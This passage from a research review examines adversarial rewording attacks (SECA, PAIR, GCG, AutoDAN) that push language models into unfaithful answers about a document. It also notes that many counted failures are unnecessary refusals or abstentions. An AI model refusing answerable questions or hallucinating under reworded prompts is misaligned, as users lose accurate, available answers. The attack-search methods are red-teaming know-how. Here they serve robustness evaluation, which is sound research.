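| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 50% | 38% | 100% | 76% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 58% | 48% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% | 60% | 36% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

GPT-5-mini lost 50 percentage points on FaithEval but only 24 on ANAH-v2. Apart from MiniMax-M2.1, no model lost more than 24 points on ANAH-v2 under either attack. Because FaithEval's documents are false, models are inclined to answer from their own knowledge, and a small change of wording may be enough to make them do so. Sharma and colleagues also removed FaithEval's original answer options, which leaves some questions vague. One question describes farmers in Wyoming who hunted the hawks that preyed on their chickens, and asks what would most likely happen next. The answer in the document is fewer chicken diseases, but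 other answers are also sensible.

If the judges are right, a successful attack gives an upper bound on faithfulness, not the lower bound the paper describes. By SECA's result, GPT-5-mini's faithfulness under the worst rewording is then at most 22%, and a better search could lower that bound. PAIR did more damage to GPT-5-chat on ANAH-v2, so SECA must have missed some failures.

The samples were small. The paper reports using 100 examples, but its percentages fit about 50 questions for each model and dataset. On that basis, the 70.3% attack success rate for GPT-5-mini on FaithEval is 26 of 37 questions, and the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

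The judges' mistakes add more uncertainty. In the human check, the two annotators rejected 25.0% and 13.2% of the answers that the judge had labeled hallucinations, as well as some of the questions it had labeled equivalent. If both kinds of error were independent and as common here as in that check, 16 to 20 of the 26 successes would be real, which is still about half of the questions that GPT-5-mini first answered faithfully. The number may be lower, because the search also favors edits that the judge mislabels.

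### Refusals and failures without a label

Many of the failures were abstentions, in which the model refused, hedged or claimed to lack information. A second classifier labelled 56.4% of the failures from the version of SECA that uses probabilities as abstentions. SECA's search targeted this result, as did GCG and AutoDAN, where abstentions made up 39.6% and 45.5% of failures. But the target is not the only cause, because PAIR did not aim for abstentions and they still made up 44.3% of its failures on the open models.

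The prompt may have made refusal easy. Four models answered with the same sentence, "Unable to answer based on given passages", so the prompt probably gave that sentence as the reply to use when a document lacked the answer. The judge's instructions are also ambiguous about refusals. They allow a good answer to state that the document does not contain enough information, so an unnecessary refusal counts as a hallucination only if the judge notices that the document contained the answer.

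Among the answers counted as successful SECA attacks on the closed models, the most common fault was bad reasoning, at 28.7%. Only 22.7% were abstentions, and only 10.7% had unsupported or invented content. The shares for all five faults add up to 80.8%, and an answer could have several labels or none, so the classifier found none of the five faults in at least 19.2% of these answers. This is another sign that the success rates are too high.

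Some failures only make the answer less informative. When asked to "List all the subsidiaries" of a bank's parent company mentioned in its annual filing, GPT-5-nano named five. When asked what the company's subsidiary companies were according to the filing, it named three, leaving out two firms that belonged to the bank and not directly to the parent. Everything in the shorter answer was true to the filing, and the reworded question no longer requested every subsidiary.

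### Whether the wording caused the failure

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the effect of a prompt edit with the effect of harmless changes. It also describes sampling answers to the unchanged prompt as a check. SECA's original tests included such a check, with 30 answers to each unedited question. Sharma and colleagues report no such check, but they set the models to choose the most likely token at each step, which should remove most of the randomness.

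The models or the judge still seem to have produced slightly different results for the same unedited questions. GPT-5-mini's clean accuracy of 72% fits 36 faithful answers out of 50, but its success rate fits 37. For GPT-5-chat, the two counts are 46 and 44.

A long search could find a failure by chance, even if random failures are rare. On the closed models, SECA could test up to 15 rewordings per round, and it stopped after five rounds without progress. If each answer had a 1% chance of failing regardless of wording, five rounds of 15 answers would contain at least one failure 53% of the time. Asking the model the selected question again before counting a success would remove most of these cases, but the paper does not report this check.

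Random failures probably can't explain all of the attacks' success, because all five models answered every original ANAH-v2 question faithfully, and the attacks still caused unfaithful answers to 10% to 40% of them. On FaithEval, where models already failed some of the original questions, asking each original question 75 times would show how much the rewording adds to the failure rate.

### The worst rewording and the average one

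These attacks test whether any damaging rewording exists, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary users will meet one. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested rewordings that were not selected for the damage they caused. They put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models and checked each rewording with both a language model and an entailment classifier. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with 92% to 98% of the checks.

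Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly and an average of 73.7% across all wordings. But for 21.0% of the questions, answers to at least two wordings received different verdicts, such as correct and incorrect, or incorrect and not attempted.

Rewording questions can also change many verdicts without changing overall accuracy, because the gains and losses cancel out. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, was 16.9% both on the original questions and when scored by the most common verdict across wordings, but that verdict differed from the original one on 23.1% of the questions.

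Faghih and colleagues report three kinds of accuracy: the average over all wordings, the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and the share that it gets right in at least one. A model that answers four out of five wordings of every question correctly would score 80% on the first measure, 0% on the second and 100% on the third. An attack that always finds a wording the model gets wrong, if there is one, would reduce this model's accuracy to 0%, even though a typical user would get correct answers 80% of the time.

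In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions, without changing their meaning, so that another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered them wrongly. They then tried its rewordings on other models, without searching for ones that worked against each model. The table shows how often a model failed on a question that it had first answered correctly, with one rewording and with the worst of five.

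| Model | SimpleQuestions: one | Worst of five | PopQA: one | Worst of five | TruthfulQA: one | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 8.3% | 17.6% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 49.8% | 65.4% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 37.3% | 81.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% |

GPT-5 failed more than twice as often with five rewordings as with one. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Sharma and colleagues, because the models here answered from memory, without a document.

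Failure rates of this kind count only questions that the model first answered correctly, so rewording can only lower the score. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant statements to logic puzzles changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's results from correct to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to correct. Accuracy hardly changed, but an attack success rate would have counted only the changes from correct to wrong.

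Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on their rewordings, which made the model more consistent without teaching it more facts. The share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. On PopQA, which was not used in training, the share answered correctly in every wording also rose, from 3.8% to 8.1%.

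### Newer models and models that reason

Sharma and colleagues describe their models as smaller and non-reasoning, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. Tests from 2026, mostly on mathematics and logic, give mixed evidence. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models of all six sizes were on average more accurate and more consistent when they reasoned at length before answering. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning model o4-mini coped well with surface changes to grade-school mathematics problems.

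Larger rewrites still cause errors. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that shuffling the premises of a puzzle changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting the premises lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 86.6% of the time. Increasing the reasoning effort did not change GPT-5.4's consistency, but it raised that of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. Of the changes tested, most models handled a switch to the passive voice best, and this change is the closest to an ordinary rewording.

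Reasoning can also make a model more sensitive to typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, the largest drop among the leading models tested. Accuracy fell less in the standard mode, although the two modes were about equally accurate on clean text.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in some tests their accuracy fell by more than 40 points. But the users in those conversations made misleading arguments, which gave the models false information rather than a reworded version of the same question. None of these tests searched for the most damaging rewording of a question about a fixed document, so they can't show whether a large reasoning model would lose as much as GPT-5-mini did.
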